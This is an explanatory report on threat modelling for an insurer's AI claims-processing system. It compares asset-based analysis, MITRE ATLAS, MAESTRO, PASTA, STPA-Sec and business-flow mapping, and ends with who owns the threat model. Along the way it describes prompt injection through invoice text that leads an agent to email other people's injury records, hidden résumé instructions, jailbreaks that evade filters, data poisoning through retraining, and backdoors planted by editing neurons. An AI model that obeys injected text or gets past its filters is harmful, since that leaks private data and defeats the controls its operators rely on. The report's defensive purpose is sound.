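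Any of the insurer's policyholders has both capabilities. The fraud classifier sees only the fields that the language model extracts, so the pattern would have to be an unusual combination of details, such as an obscure garage and a rare repair. A fraudster could file several small, genuine claims with that combination, which the insurer would pay and archive as honest. After retraining, the classifier might treat the combination as a sign of honesty, and the fraudster could then use it in false claims. He wouldn't need to break into anything, and each capability looks harmless on its own. The method shows only that an attack is possible, so testing is needed to find out how many claims he would have to file.

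The team also doesn't have to fix the weakness where it arises. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest checking a model's output against a second source instead of retraining the model. For the insurer, that source could be a simple rule that sends repeated claims naming the same garage to an adjuster.

Recording capabilities has two practical advantages. A hardware specialist who knows little about machine learning can report that a fault lets an attacker briefly change the model's settings while it runs, and a machine-learning specialist can recognise that as a route to evasion without understanding the hardware. Also, when someone publishes a new attack, the team can compare its requirements with the existing table instead of analysing the whole system again.

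### Intel's document-retrieval case

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tried the method on Enterprise RAG, a system that answers employees' questions from company documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input. The passages come from a vector database, which stores text as lists of numbers so that software can search it by meaning.

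They listed seven assets: the company's documents, the model that converts text to numbers, the vector database, the language model, the data used to adapt it to the company, users' questions, and the answers. For the vector database, they distinguished three attacker capabilities. An attacker who can read it could extract sensitive content, one who can write to it could plant malicious entries, and one who can only add entries could insert false material but not alter existing entries.

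The researchers then examined jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. An attacker would have to control the question, get past the filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and receive an unfiltered answer. The database and documents were strongly protected, but careful wording might get past the filters, so the researchers concentrated their defences on the filters.

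The case shows that a team can follow the procedure on a realistic design, but it gives little reason to think the team would find more threats this way than by working from a diagram. The researchers report no comparison with another method, and an experienced reviewer would probably have suspected the filters anyway. The second requirement nearly restates the attack, since a jailbreak consists mostly of getting past the filter.

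### How MITRE ATLAS is organised

The best-known attack library for AI is ATLAS, which the US research non-profit MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes three main kinds of entry. Tactics are an attacker's goals, such as getting initial access or stealing data. Techniques are ways of achieving those goals, some with narrower sub-techniques. Case studies show how particular attacks combined several techniques in sequence.

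ATLAS borrows 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK and adds two that ATT&CK lacked. "AI Model Access" covers the attacker's level of access to a model, from sending it queries to holding its files. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model or crafting a misleading input. MITRE (2026) gives most techniques plain names, such as Create Proxy AI Model, Evade AI Model and Poison Training Data.

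The library has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. The training company EC-Council puts the number of mitigations at 35, up from 26.

Many of the additions concern AI agents, and some of these came from Zenity, a company that sells security for them. One technique covers stealing data through an agent's own tools, for example by getting the agent to send an email, edit a document or update a customer record. According to Zenity, another technique, added in early 2026, covers attackers who hide inside the services that agents normally call so that their traffic looks routine.

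A library entry describes an attack in general terms, and the team has to supply the details that make it a threat to its own system. Take the technique of removing data through an agent's tools. The insurer's present language model only fills in fields and has no tools, so the team can mark the technique as not applicable and record why. The answer changes if the insurer goes ahead with an agent that writes to garages and looks up old claims. The entry in the threat model might then read:

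- **Attacker:** a claimant working with a dishonest garage
- **Conditions:** the agent can read the whole archive and write to any address it finds in an invoice
- **Action:** a line in the invoice tells the agent to include details of similar past claims in its request for an estimate
- **Consequence:** other people's injury records leave in an ordinary-looking email
- **Response:** let the agent open only the current claim, and send messages only to garages on an approved list

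ATLAS provided the idea for the action. Everything else came from knowledge of the insurer.

Case studies help identify attacks that take several steps. In 2020, Microsoft's red team, a group that plays the attacker, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy misjudged, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. A fraudster could try the same against the insurer's classifier, though far more slowly.

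CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, which is only loosely true, since Microsoft was attacking itself. MITRE's maturity labels, introduced in September 2025, make the distinction clearer. A technique labelled "feasible", for example, has worked only in a research or academic setting. The difference affects priorities because, as *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out, a documented threat has not necessarily been demonstrated against an agent.

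### The seven layers of MAESTRO

ATLAS follows the order of an attack, while MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) sorts threats by the part of the technology they affect. Huang (2025) published MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The examples below assume that the insurer has given tools to its language model.

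| Layer | Contents | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core AI model | An invoice contains text crafted to make the model misread the total |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, and the preparation and retrieval of data | Someone plants false outcomes in the archive |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library arrives with malicious code in it |
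| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An intruder takes over the server that runs the agent |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | Someone alters the fraud figures to hide missed cases |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers, including AI used for security | A fraudster evades an AI tool that watches for suspicious logins |
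| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | A program posing as a garage's agent sends false estimates |

The team assigns each part of its system to a layer, goes through Huang's list of threats for each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers. It then assesses the risks, plans its responses, and puts them in place while watching for new threats.

Cross-layer attacks are the best reason to use the framework. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and plants bad data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next version of the model. The insurer's monthly retraining would allow the same sequence. An intruder on a server (layer 4) could relabel past frauds as honest (layer 2) and wait for the next classifier to be trained on them (layer 1). Separate teams for the servers, data and models might each see only one step.

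It can be hard to decide which layer something belongs in, just as it was hard to place agents on a data flow diagram. The fraud classifier could go in layer 1 as a model or in layer 6 as a control, and Huang lists data poisoning under both layers 1 and 2. Huang also ranks threats by likelihood and impact, an approach Microsoft warns against. Huang reports no test of how many threats the layers help people find.

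Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (2026) assigns MAESTRO to "What are we working on?" and ATLAS to "What can go wrong?". This division is too simple, since most of Huang's MAESTRO framework lists things that can go wrong. But the article is right that a taxonomy alone isn't enough, because a team that reads ATLAS without a description of its own system can't tell which entries apply.

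### What each view adds to the claims model

Evasion is the most obvious gap in the diagram-based analysis. ATLAS lists it as a technique, Evade AI Model, so a team working through the library will come across it even if nobody in the meeting has heard of it. The asset view adds the rule against automated refusals, the priority given to a ruinous theft, and the backdoor that a fraudster could build from honest claims. It also exposes the diagram's hidden assumption that nobody tampered with the language model before the insurer received it.

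Both views take a long time to work through. If the team spent the second hour of its meeting on ATLAS's 170 techniques and sub-techniques, it would have 21 seconds for each, less than half the time it had for each STRIDE question. CyberDefenders recommends going tactic by tactic, which would allow nearly four minutes for each of the 16 tactics, and considering what access the system exposes. For example, a model that retrains on users' data is exposed to poisoning, and one with tools is exposed to prompt injection that leads to real actions.

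Attack libraries are also little help with failures that have no attacker. The language model can invent a repair that appears in none of the documents, even if nobody has used a technique in ATLAS. A team that has listed correct responses as an asset has a reason to consider this failure, and so does a team using the PHANTOM-B prompts.

### Long lists, late entries and hidden parts

Shostack has long objected that lists of assets grow without helping anyone decide what to do. Intel's definition shows how, because Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count stepping stones to other assets as assets too. If a thief wants encrypted personal data, the list includes the key as well as the data. By that rule, the insurer would soon be listing every password and server it owns.

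The objection applies to a team that stops once it has a list. Intel's method goes further, because comparing capabilities with an attack's requirements shows whether the attack is feasible and which capability to remove. But someone must first break each attack down into its requirements. Intel was still building a shared collection of these breakdowns in 2025, so a team adopting the method then would have had to write many itself. The insurer could begin with half a dozen assets and the attacks it fears most, then add an asset only when an attack requires it.

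Attack libraries have the opposite weakness, because they can list only attacks that somebody has already found and written up. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. The best framework, a list for agents from the security community OWASP, covered only 65.3% of the threats, and five threats appeared in none of the 16. The comparison put older libraries at a disadvantage, because the researchers deliberately chose threats that differ from those facing a single model. They had a generative model propose about 1,700 candidates, and a single certified specialist did the initial review. The 65.3% figure is also hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework covered a majority of any one category.

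MITRE has shortened the delay. It now updates ATLAS monthly and has begun publishing rapid reports on major incidents (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). When people began attacking the agent program OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) matched the incidents to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on. Blocking one of these may stop a new, uncatalogued attack if it still needs that step. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also updating its catalogue, and in November 2026 it published Maia Hamin's draft of a new taxonomy under the same title as the one by Vassilev and colleagues.

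Faster catalogue updates help with attacks more than with defences. The survey *Agents of Chaos* found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard in the literature on agents. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard in only 278 of them, and it gave strong coverage in 32. A team that copies a recommended defence from a catalogue should therefore record whether anyone has tested it against the attack it is meant to stop.

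The remaining objection, from Intel, concerns parts of the system that the team cannot see. To decide whether an ATLAS attack applies, the team has to trace each step of the attack through its system, but some steps may take place where a supplier collected data or trained a model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that the team state an assumption about such a part where it enters the system, and justify it by the producer's reputation, records of the part's origin, or wide use and study by others. Two products that use the same model can share the assumption, though its consequences may differ.

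A model's good reputation is weak protection if someone altered the file on its way to the buyer. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, can plant hidden behaviour in a capable agent. Advanced AI agents could detect the edits by looking for anomalies in the model's settings. The insurer should therefore record where the file came from, who checked it and how.

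Users of ATLAS can write down the same assumption, since the library already includes attacks on the AI supply chain. Intel's criticism therefore applies more to teams that don't write it down than to libraries. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also recommend using both views where possible. The insurer should therefore keep the table of capabilities and check it against each new ATLAS release. It should also repeat the check whenever it replaces the language model, because the old justification covered a different model file.

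## Starting from the business flow

The insurer loses money from a low fraud score only when the payment service applies the £1,000 rule to it. A business flow is the series of steps, decisions, hand-offs and payments by which an organisation delivers something, including manual steps. People who start from the business flow hold that a model's error matters through the decision, payment or action that follows it, so they think a team has to map what the organisation does with a model's output before it can find or rank the threats.

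An example in *SAIF in the real world* (Chuvakin and Stone, 2025) supports ranking threats this way. It imagines prompt injection against three systems. "Boardy" summarises a company's internal documents for new employees, "Speaky" chats with anyone on the internet, and "SupportBot 3000" cancels orders and makes replacement purchases for customers. Chuvakin and Stone, who work for Google Cloud, consider the risk higher for Speaky than for Boardy, and highest for SupportBot 3000 because it acts on what it reads. A catalogue of attacks would not show these differences, because it would list prompt injection in the same way for all three systems.

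The argument for starting from the business flow is that testers otherwise concentrate on the model. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, cite 2025 research by Sinha, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Sinha found that testers who attack generative AI tend to neglect the system around the model and the real-world harm an attack would do.

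### What the map adds to the diagram

A business-flow map records who decides, within what limits, how long each step takes, how much money moves, which checks people make, and what staff do when a step fails. The insurer's data flow diagram has an arrow from the classifier to the payment service, but it doesn't show that the classifier triggers 600 payments a day or that nobody looks at their total until the end of the month. The insurer's business-flow map might look like this.

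| Step | Who or what decides | Limit or check | Timing | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Language model | Code checks for missing fields | Seconds | Adjusters type in the fields |
| Score the claim | Classifier | Low score or not | Seconds | Every claim goes to an adjuster |
| Pay automatically | Payment rule | Low score and under £1,000 | Same day, 600 a day | Payments wait |
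| Review by hand | Ten adjusters | Their own judgement | 400 a day | Claims wait |
| Reconcile payments | Finance | Payments match claims, and the total is near the forecast | Last day of the month | Finance asks for an investigation |
| Retrain the classifier | Data scientists | None on individual outcomes | The following night | The old classifier stays in use |

The last column already contains a problem. If the classifier breaks down, all 1,000 daily claims go to adjusters who can handle 400, so the backlog grows by 600 a day. After a few days, somebody will probably suggest paying the small claims without a score. An attacker who knew this could try to crash the classifier instead of deceiving it.

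ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, recommends this kind of mapping in a 2025 white paper. The team starts with business objectives and key processes, then draws a process flow or value chain with inputs, outputs and outside parties. It places boundaries wherever the organisation's control over an asset or process diminishes. By that definition, the insurer has a boundary at the garages, because it relies on invoices it doesn't write.

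ISACA's own AI example shows how easily a team can return to focusing on the technology instead of the business flow. A bank maps its fraud detection system in a data flow diagram of transaction data, a cloud server and a model, with a boundary at the cloud provider. The example leaves out what the bank does when the model flags a payment and how long the customer then waits.

### Building the map

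The team should begin with one flow whose failure would cause serious harm, much as financial regulators have firms identify their critical functions before a test. It also has to choose where the flow starts and ends. If the insurer's map ended at the payment, it would leave out reconciliation and retraining.

Next the team interviews the people who carry out the steps, preferably with a recent case in front of them. The banking example in *Application Threat Modeling via the PASTA Methodology* (UcedaVelez, 2013) includes staff from threat intelligence, information security, fraud and risk, legal, business and engineering. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* has a similar list, starting with the owners of the business use case. Neither list clearly includes the staff who handle individual cases, although they know which checks people skip on a busy day. The insurer could start by interviewing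 these staff.

| Person | Question |
|---|---|
| Adjuster | What do you do differently when the queue is long? |
| Claims manager | Who can change the £1,000 limit, and how quickly? |
| Finance clerk | When would you first notice that too much money had gone out? |
| Fraud investigator | If a paid claim turns out to be false, who corrects the archive? |
| Data scientist | What would make you cancel a retraining run? |
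| Call-centre worker | What can a caller persuade you to change? |

People describe the procedure they are supposed to follow, which may differ from what they do, so the team should compare the draft map with the logs. It can search a month of records for payments with no score, changes to the limit, and implausibly fast approvals. An adjuster who handles 40 claims in an eight-hour day spends an average of 12 minutes on each. If the logs show hundreds of claims approved in under a minute each on Friday afternoons, some claims are not getting the human check shown on the map.

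Searching every record is a better way to find bypassed steps than reading a few files. If staff bypass a step in 2% of cases, a random sample of 50 claims has a 36% chance of containing no examples (0.98^50). A sample of 150 reduces that chance to 5%. Reading files still helps explain why a bypass happens, as does spending an afternoon beside an adjuster. Some work leaves no log, such as a phone call in which a manager tells the team to clear the backlog by Friday.

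### From business objectives to attacks

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, turns a company's objectives into a ranked list of risks in seven stages. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana created it and published a book about it in 2015. UcedaVélez's firm, VerSprite, sells PASTA as a service. In his 2013 slides, he asks how an injection attack matters to the business beyond its score of 9.4 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

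| Stage | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Define objectives | Aim to pay genuine small claims within a day and lose under £50,000 a month to fraud |
| 2. Define technical scope | List the form, the models, the payment service and the servers they run on |
| 3. Decompose the application | Draw the data flows and boundaries, and list who can make each request |
| 4. Analyse threats | Ask investigators and other insurers how fraudsters work |
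| 5. Analyse weaknesses | Note that automatic payments have no daily total |
| 6. Model attacks | Set out the steps from buying a policy to collecting the money, and try them with test claims |
| 7. Analyse risk and impact | Estimate the loss, compare it with the target and choose countermeasures |

Objectives give the team something to measure a threat against. According to VerSprite's *Understanding PASTA Threat Modeling*, a finding counts as high risk only if the team can trace it to a business objective and to a plausible attacker. PASTA also follows an attack beyond the software. In UcedaVelez's example of an online bank with three million customers, a fraudster who has stolen a password sends money to a mule, a person who receives stolen funds, and the mule passes it on. Each of those steps gives the bank another chance to stop the theft. However, under VerSprite's rule, a failure with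 no attacker, such as the language model inventing a repair on its own, could never count as high risk.

For the last stage, UcedaVelez gives a formula for the risk that remains after countermeasures:

remaining risk = (probability of the threat × probability of the vulnerability ÷ countermeasures) × impact

Suppose the insurer expects a wave of false claims to cost £190,000, with a 50% chance that someone tries it in a given month and an 80% chance that it works. Without countermeasures (a divisor of 1), the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × £190,000 = £76,000 a month. If the team rates a cap on payments as a 4, the risk falls to £19,000, well below its £50,000 target. If it rates the same cap as a 1.5, the risk is about £50,700, just above the target. UcedaVelez gives no scale for these ratings, so the team would do better to estimate directly how much the cap reduces the chance of success.

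PASTA also doesn't guarantee that anyone will map the business flow. *PASTA Threat Modeling*, a course text from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, finds many similarities between the first stage, which sets business objectives, and the requirements step in Microsoft's development process. The third stage maps data flows among the application's components, so a team could state a business objective in the first stage and still leave out the adjusters in the third. The insurer needs to carry the objective through the later stages by treating adjusters and managers as part of the system it decomposes.

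The full PASTA method takes a lot of work. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* recommends drawing on a business impact analysis (an estimate of what losing each activity would cost), existing architecture records, attack libraries, data on exploited flaws, and adversarial testing. It acknowledges that a small team is unlikely to do all this for every system, that PASTA's documentation specifies no minimum version, and that it has no data comparing the results of full and lighter versions.

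### Setting a model in its process

Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023. The last of its six elements is to "contextualize AI system risks in surrounding business processes". In its summary of the framework, Google describes this as an end-to-end risk assessment covering where data came from, how the organisation validates it and how the system behaves in use, supported by automated performance checks.

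Google's longer guide recommends that an organisation appoint a team that understands AI risk and list its models with the risk of each use. The organisation then applies its privacy, security and supplier policies throughout each model's life, and decides which duties are its own and which are a supplier's. It also decides how much risk it will tolerate for each use, so that a model affecting someone's health or finances gets stronger protection than one used for marketing. Chuvakin and Stone first apply the sixth element before anyone collects data, when the organisation can still decide that a use is too risky to pursue, and return to it at deployment and during monitoring.

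This puts the business question at the right time, but Google says little about how to map a process. The *SAIF Map* covers four areas (data, infrastructure, model and application) but not the business process. Google's guide also suggests that a model that detects fraud may raise fewer complex issues than one that predicts credit risk. At the insurer, however, the fraud score helps decide which claimants get paid today and which join a queue, so the step that follows the score is a better guide to the risk than the category "fraud detection".

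Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes*, propose a way to connect the two levels. They argue that existing frameworks deal with risks to applications and leave the business process underexplored. Their method has three steps:

1. Identify the relevant concepts in the literature, such as the parts of an AI agent, the threats to each part and the security properties each threat can violate.
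2. Describe the business process and assign the properties that each activity needs.
3. Work out which of those properties an AI agent could compromise.

The example is recruitment. Receiving applications requires confidentiality, because outsiders might extract the company's hiring criteria. Selecting the best applications requires "response integrity", meaning that the selection is correct. The agent contains a language model, so it is open to prompt injection, which can violate response integrity. A candidate could hide an instruction in a résumé and be shortlisted over better applicants. The analysis indicates that this agent should not select candidates alone. The process owner can choose a different agent or have a person inspect and verify the results.

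The same reasoning applies to the insurer. Automatic payment requires the language model to produce correct fields, and a line in an invoice could corrupt them. Having a person check every automatic payment would be expensive. An adjuster handles 40 claims a day, or 800 in a month of 20 working days, so checking all 12,000 automatic payments each month would require 15 more adjusters. A random check of 5% would cover 600 claims a month, or 30 a day, which would take three-quarters of one adjuster's time. If 200 false claims came through in a month, the sample would contain about ten of them.

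Those numbers have to come from the business-flow map, because Engelberg and colleagues record each property only as "ok" or "not ok". Their published example has no volumes, delays or sums of money. They describe the work as preliminary and plan to interview experts to assess its usefulness. For now, it is mainly useful for linking a weakness in a component to the activity that depends on that component.

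### Working back from losses

STPA-Sec starts with the outcomes an organisation can't accept and works back to the attacks that could cause them. It extends STPA, a method for preventing accidents in systems such as aircraft. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security* and designed it for a team of security, operations and domain experts. They wanted to shift attention from threats to the system structure that lets a threat cause a loss.

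Losses can occur even when no part of a system fails, though security engineers usually look for a part that an attacker can break. Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect such losses in *STPA Handbook*. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The device disabled cars travelling on a ferry, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas also point out that analysing components separately assumes there are no feedback loops between them, such as the one created by the insurer's monthly retraining.

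The analysis has four steps. First, the team names the losses and the hazards, which are conditions that may lead to a loss. For the insurer, the losses might be money it cannot recover and hardship to genuine claimants. The corresponding hazards would be that false claims qualify for automatic payment and that genuine claims wait more than ten days.

In the second step, the team draws who controls what. At the insurer, the claims manager sets the limit, the payment rule applies it, and payments follow. The drawing also includes the feedback each controller receives. The manager sees the queue length every morning but fraud losses only once a month.

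In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions, meaning actions or omissions that could create a hazard under certain conditions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software containing machine learning, lists six ways a control action can go wrong. The table shows how these could apply to two of the insurer's actions.

| Problem | Paying a claim automatically | Setting the limit |
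|---|---|---|
| Absent | A genuine small claim gets no payment | Nobody lowers the limit during a wave of fraud |
| Incorrect | The system pays a false claim | The manager raises the limit while fraud is rising |
| Mistimed | The system pays before it learns that the policy has lapsed | The manager lowers the limit after the money has gone |
| Wrong sequence | The system pays before checking the bank account | The manager raises the limit before anyone tests the classifier on larger claims |
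| Prolonged | Payments continue after staff suspect fraud | A temporary increase stays in force for months |
| Stopped too soon | A fault halts payments with half the day's claims unpaid | A temporary reduction ends while the fraud continues |

In the fourth step, the team asks why each unsafe action might happen. The manager might raise the limit while fraud is rising because they can see the long queue but not the fraud. A hailstorm could cause that queue, or a fraudster could create it deliberately. Accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent (Walsh et al.), so one fix may prevent both. The insurer could show an estimate of current fraud beside the queue length, require finance to approve any increase in the limit, and make each increase expire after a week.

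Starting from losses can also change the design more radically than adding controls would. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, used STPA to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a hostile state. They contrast "goals and losses first" with "threat first". After describing the process steps and a generic architecture, they removed the steps and features the centre didn't need. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and few people on site, and it tolerates delays. The insurer can't disconnect from its customers, but it could ask whether a claim has to be paid on the same day. A two-day delay would give it time to notice a cluster of similar claims.

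STPA is laborious and needs experts, so the insurer should apply it only to a few important actions, such as paying a claim or changing the limit.

### Two hundred false claims

In 2023, the security community OWASP added "Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows" to its list of ten risks to APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. The category covers attacks that use a system as its designers intended, but excessively. OWASP added it because of new threats, according to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* lists the 2023 edition as the latest.

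ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* (2024) quotes an OWASP example in which an attacker buys all the stock of a popular product and resells it at a higher price. Every purchase is valid. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows?* contrasts this kind of abuse, which stays within permitted boundaries, with attacks such as getting past a login. The attacker usually learns how the business works, finds a flow worth abusing and automates it. OWASP expects little technical impact, according to the Japanese edition of its entry, *API6:2023 (Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows)*. Monitoring for crashes and break-ins may therefore miss the abuse while the business loses money.

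Suppose a gang has learned about the insurer's £1,000 limit. It buys policies under many names and files 200 false claims in a month, each for £950 and each worded like an ordinary minor repair. The classifier scores them low, and the system pays:

200 × £950 = £190,000

That is only ten false claims a day among 600 automatic payments. Limiting claims per policy wouldn't help if each false claim were made on a different policy.

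Finance reconciles the payments on the last day of the month, after the £190,000 has gone. Each payment matches a claim, so that check passes. If automatic payments normally total about £6 million, the excess is about 3%, which icy roads could also explain. Even if a finance clerk becomes suspicious, the investigation won't finish before the data scientists retrain the classifier the next night, so the 200 claims enter the training data as honest cases.

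The 200 false claims make up only 1% of the month's 20,000 outcomes, but they could be a much larger share of similar claims. If the archive contains only 50 genuine claims for the same repair at the same garages, 80% of the examples of that pattern are now false claims labelled honest. This shifts the scores in the gang's favour, though the team would have to test by how much. If the gang repeats the fraud every month for a year, it steals £2.28 million.

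The map shows where the insurer could add defences without changing the model. The insurer could cap the total it pays automatically through any one garage or bank account in a week. It could also keep automatic payments out of the training data for three months to give investigators time to correct the outcomes, though the classifier would then learn about new kinds of fraud later. Finally, it needs a way for investigators to send those corrections to the archive, because the present map has no step for this.

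### The queue and the limit

Another attacker, or the same gang, could use doubtful claims instead of convincing ones. Suppose 2,000 claims with odd details arrive on a Monday, on top of the usual intake. The classifier does its job and sends them to the adjusters, who handle 400 claims a day:

2,000 ÷ 400 = 5 working days

If the adjusters take claims in order, a genuine claimant who joins the queue on Tuesday waits five working days longer than usual. The adjusters have no spare capacity, so the delay won't shrink after the attack stops. One colleague borrowed from another department would take 50 working days to clear the extra claims. If the adjusters had to clear them in a week, their workload would double to 800 claims a day, leaving six minutes for each, and their hurried decisions would also enter the archive.

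Complaints rise, and somebody proposes raising the automatic limit to £1,500. Doubtful claims would stay in the queue because of their scores, but low-scoring claims between £1,000 and £1,500 would leave it. If there are 100 of these a day, the backlog disappears in 20 working days. To the claims manager, this looks like a sensible response to a busy period.

It also raises the value of every false claim that gets through. The gang can now ask for £1,450 per claim, so 200 claims bring in £290,000, £100,000 more than before. In the worst case, an attacker who took over the payment decision could steal up to £21 million a month (14,000 payments of up to £1,500), compared with £12 million under the old limit. A manager with the proper authority changed the limit for a reason that the attacker created, without any intruder touching the software or the payment rule.

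### What the other starting points would find

A team working from the system diagram or from assets and known attacks would find some of these threats.

| Threat | System diagram | Assets and known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| False claims get low scores | Likely to miss it, since STRIDE doesn't prompt for evasion | Would find it in an attack library |
| Losses reach £190,000 before anyone checks | Likely to miss it | Could find it when estimating impact |
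| Paid false claims enter retraining as honest | Could find it, since the loop is on the drawing | Would find it, since policyholders can add to the training data |
| Doubtful claims delay genuine ones | Would find it as denial of service | Could find it through ATLAS, which covers junk data that wastes analysts' time |
| The delay leads a manager to raise the limit | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it |

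The claim that a team must map the business before it can *find* threats is therefore too strong. The insurer's STRIDE table already included someone who files hundreds of odd-looking claims, and its record of attacker capabilities showed that any policyholder can add to the training data. The case for mapping the business before *ranking* threats is stronger. "Denial of service" on the referrals to adjusters could mean a delay of an hour or a week, depending on how many adjusters there are and how busy they are. The insurer has ten, all fully occupied, but that number is not on the diagram or in ATLAS's list of techniques.

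The change of limit is the clearest addition, because it happens in a manager's office. Still, an adjuster at a STRIDE meeting might have predicted it from experience. Some of the benefit of business-flow mapping may come from the people who take part. If so, a team could get some of that benefit by inviting the same people to a meeting about any kind of diagram.

The map also leaves out threats that a team would find with the other methods. A model that reveals a claimant's injury does harm even if no decision or payment follows. The sequence of claims, reviews and payments also wouldn't prompt a team to ask who can download the classifier from the model store.

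## Who owns the threat model

When the claims manager raises the limit for automatic payment to £1,500, the insurer's threat model goes out of date, and the people who wrote it may never hear of the change. Companies try to prevent this by naming an owner, but "owner" covers four jobs: drafting the threat model, which means running the meeting and writing up the entries; keeping it current as the system changes; deciding which risks to accept; and answering to the board, the regulator or the customers if an attack succeeds.

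People who disagree about who owns a threat model often have different jobs in mind: drafting it, keeping it current, accepting risks, and answering for the result. One person could do all four, but each has different requirements. A good drafter knows the system and how people attack it. Whoever keeps the threat model current has to hear about changes early. Accepting a risk requires authority over the money at stake, and answering for the result requires enough seniority to have prevented a bad one.

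### The architect, the engineers or everyone

The argument for the security architect is that they are independent of the engineering team and see several systems at once. A team that has promised a release by Friday has a reason to call a threat unlikely, and an architect outside the team doesn't share that deadline. If the insurer's home-insurance team keeps its models in the same store as the motor team, the two teams' diagrams may both omit that an intruder in one system can reach the other's classifier.

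The difficulty is time. Suppose one architect covers 30 systems and spends four hours a month on each, including a two-hour meeting. That takes 120 of about 160 working hours a month, which leaves about 40 for all other design work. The architect will probably hear about changes late.

Shostack argued in August 2026, under the heading "Engineers at the center", that engineers should own the threat model. Companies have long tried to add security to finished systems, and in his view they have failed expensively. He therefore wants engineers to understand much of what senior security engineers understand, though they need not be as skilled at applying it. Engineers also know about a change to the code before anyone else does. The weakness of this position is that a team would be reviewing its own work.

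*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, by Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), had already suggested dividing the work. Machine-learning developers would do the threat modelling and assess an attack's impact, while an independent team would attack the system to assess the likelihood. This keeps an outside check without making the architect write everything. But developers can't easily judge impact on their own. At the insurer, a data scientist can say how often the classifier would be wrong, but the claims manager knows how a ten-day queue affects customers.

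Microsoft's 2026 guidance on AI risk calls threat modelling "a shared responsibility across engineering, product, and design". Some of the failures it describes are for product managers and designers to address. People over-rely on wrong answers when the design makes errors hard to spot, and whoever runs the product decides whether to limit its scope.

The danger of sharing ownership is that each department waits for another. Some professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described this problem, saying departments were uninterested in being responsible for AI compliance, especially for keeping its documents. Technical staff talked about vulnerabilities in the system, while people in marketing and business development thought accountability lay with outside providers or the compliance department.

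*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found something similar in an experiment on teams of AI agents. The teams checked for safety problems and fixed them less reliably than a single agent did. Naming a safety lead restored the single agent's pattern, but a safety document alone did not. AI agents are a doubtful guide to how people behave at work, so this is at most a hint that naming a responsible person does more than writing a policy.

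Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, proposes a business owner, a technical owner and a risk-oversight owner for each significant use of AI, with one of them accountable for the outcome. It also recommends that companies record who can approve a system, who can pause it and whom they must consult. This seems the most workable way to share ownership, because many people can contribute while it remains clear who makes the decisions and who is accountable.

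### Who would do what at the insurer

The insurer could divide the work as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the threat model | The architect runs the meeting, and engineers, data scientists, an adjuster and the claims manager supply the facts | Nobody knows the whole flow |
| Keep it current | The engineering lead for the claims system | Already sees every software change, and can require others to report theirs |
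| Accept risks | The claims manager for small amounts, and the finance director above them | They control the limit and the money |
| Answer for the result | The chief operating officer | Can overrule both claims and engineering |

The claims manager matters most here because setting the payment limit already means accepting risk. A manager who raises it to £1,500 to shorten the queue lets the gang with 200 false claims take an extra £100,000 a month, twice the insurer's entire target for fraud. The manager may not see raising the limit as a security decision.

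Putting the claims manager's authority in writing would make the decision visible. If the manager may accept up to £10,000 a month of extra exposure, and we assume 200 undetected claims a month, they can raise the limit by £50 on their own (200 × £50 = £10,000). The finance director decides on any larger increase. This also corrects an imbalance in incentives, since the claims manager gets the complaints about the queue and finance bears the losses.

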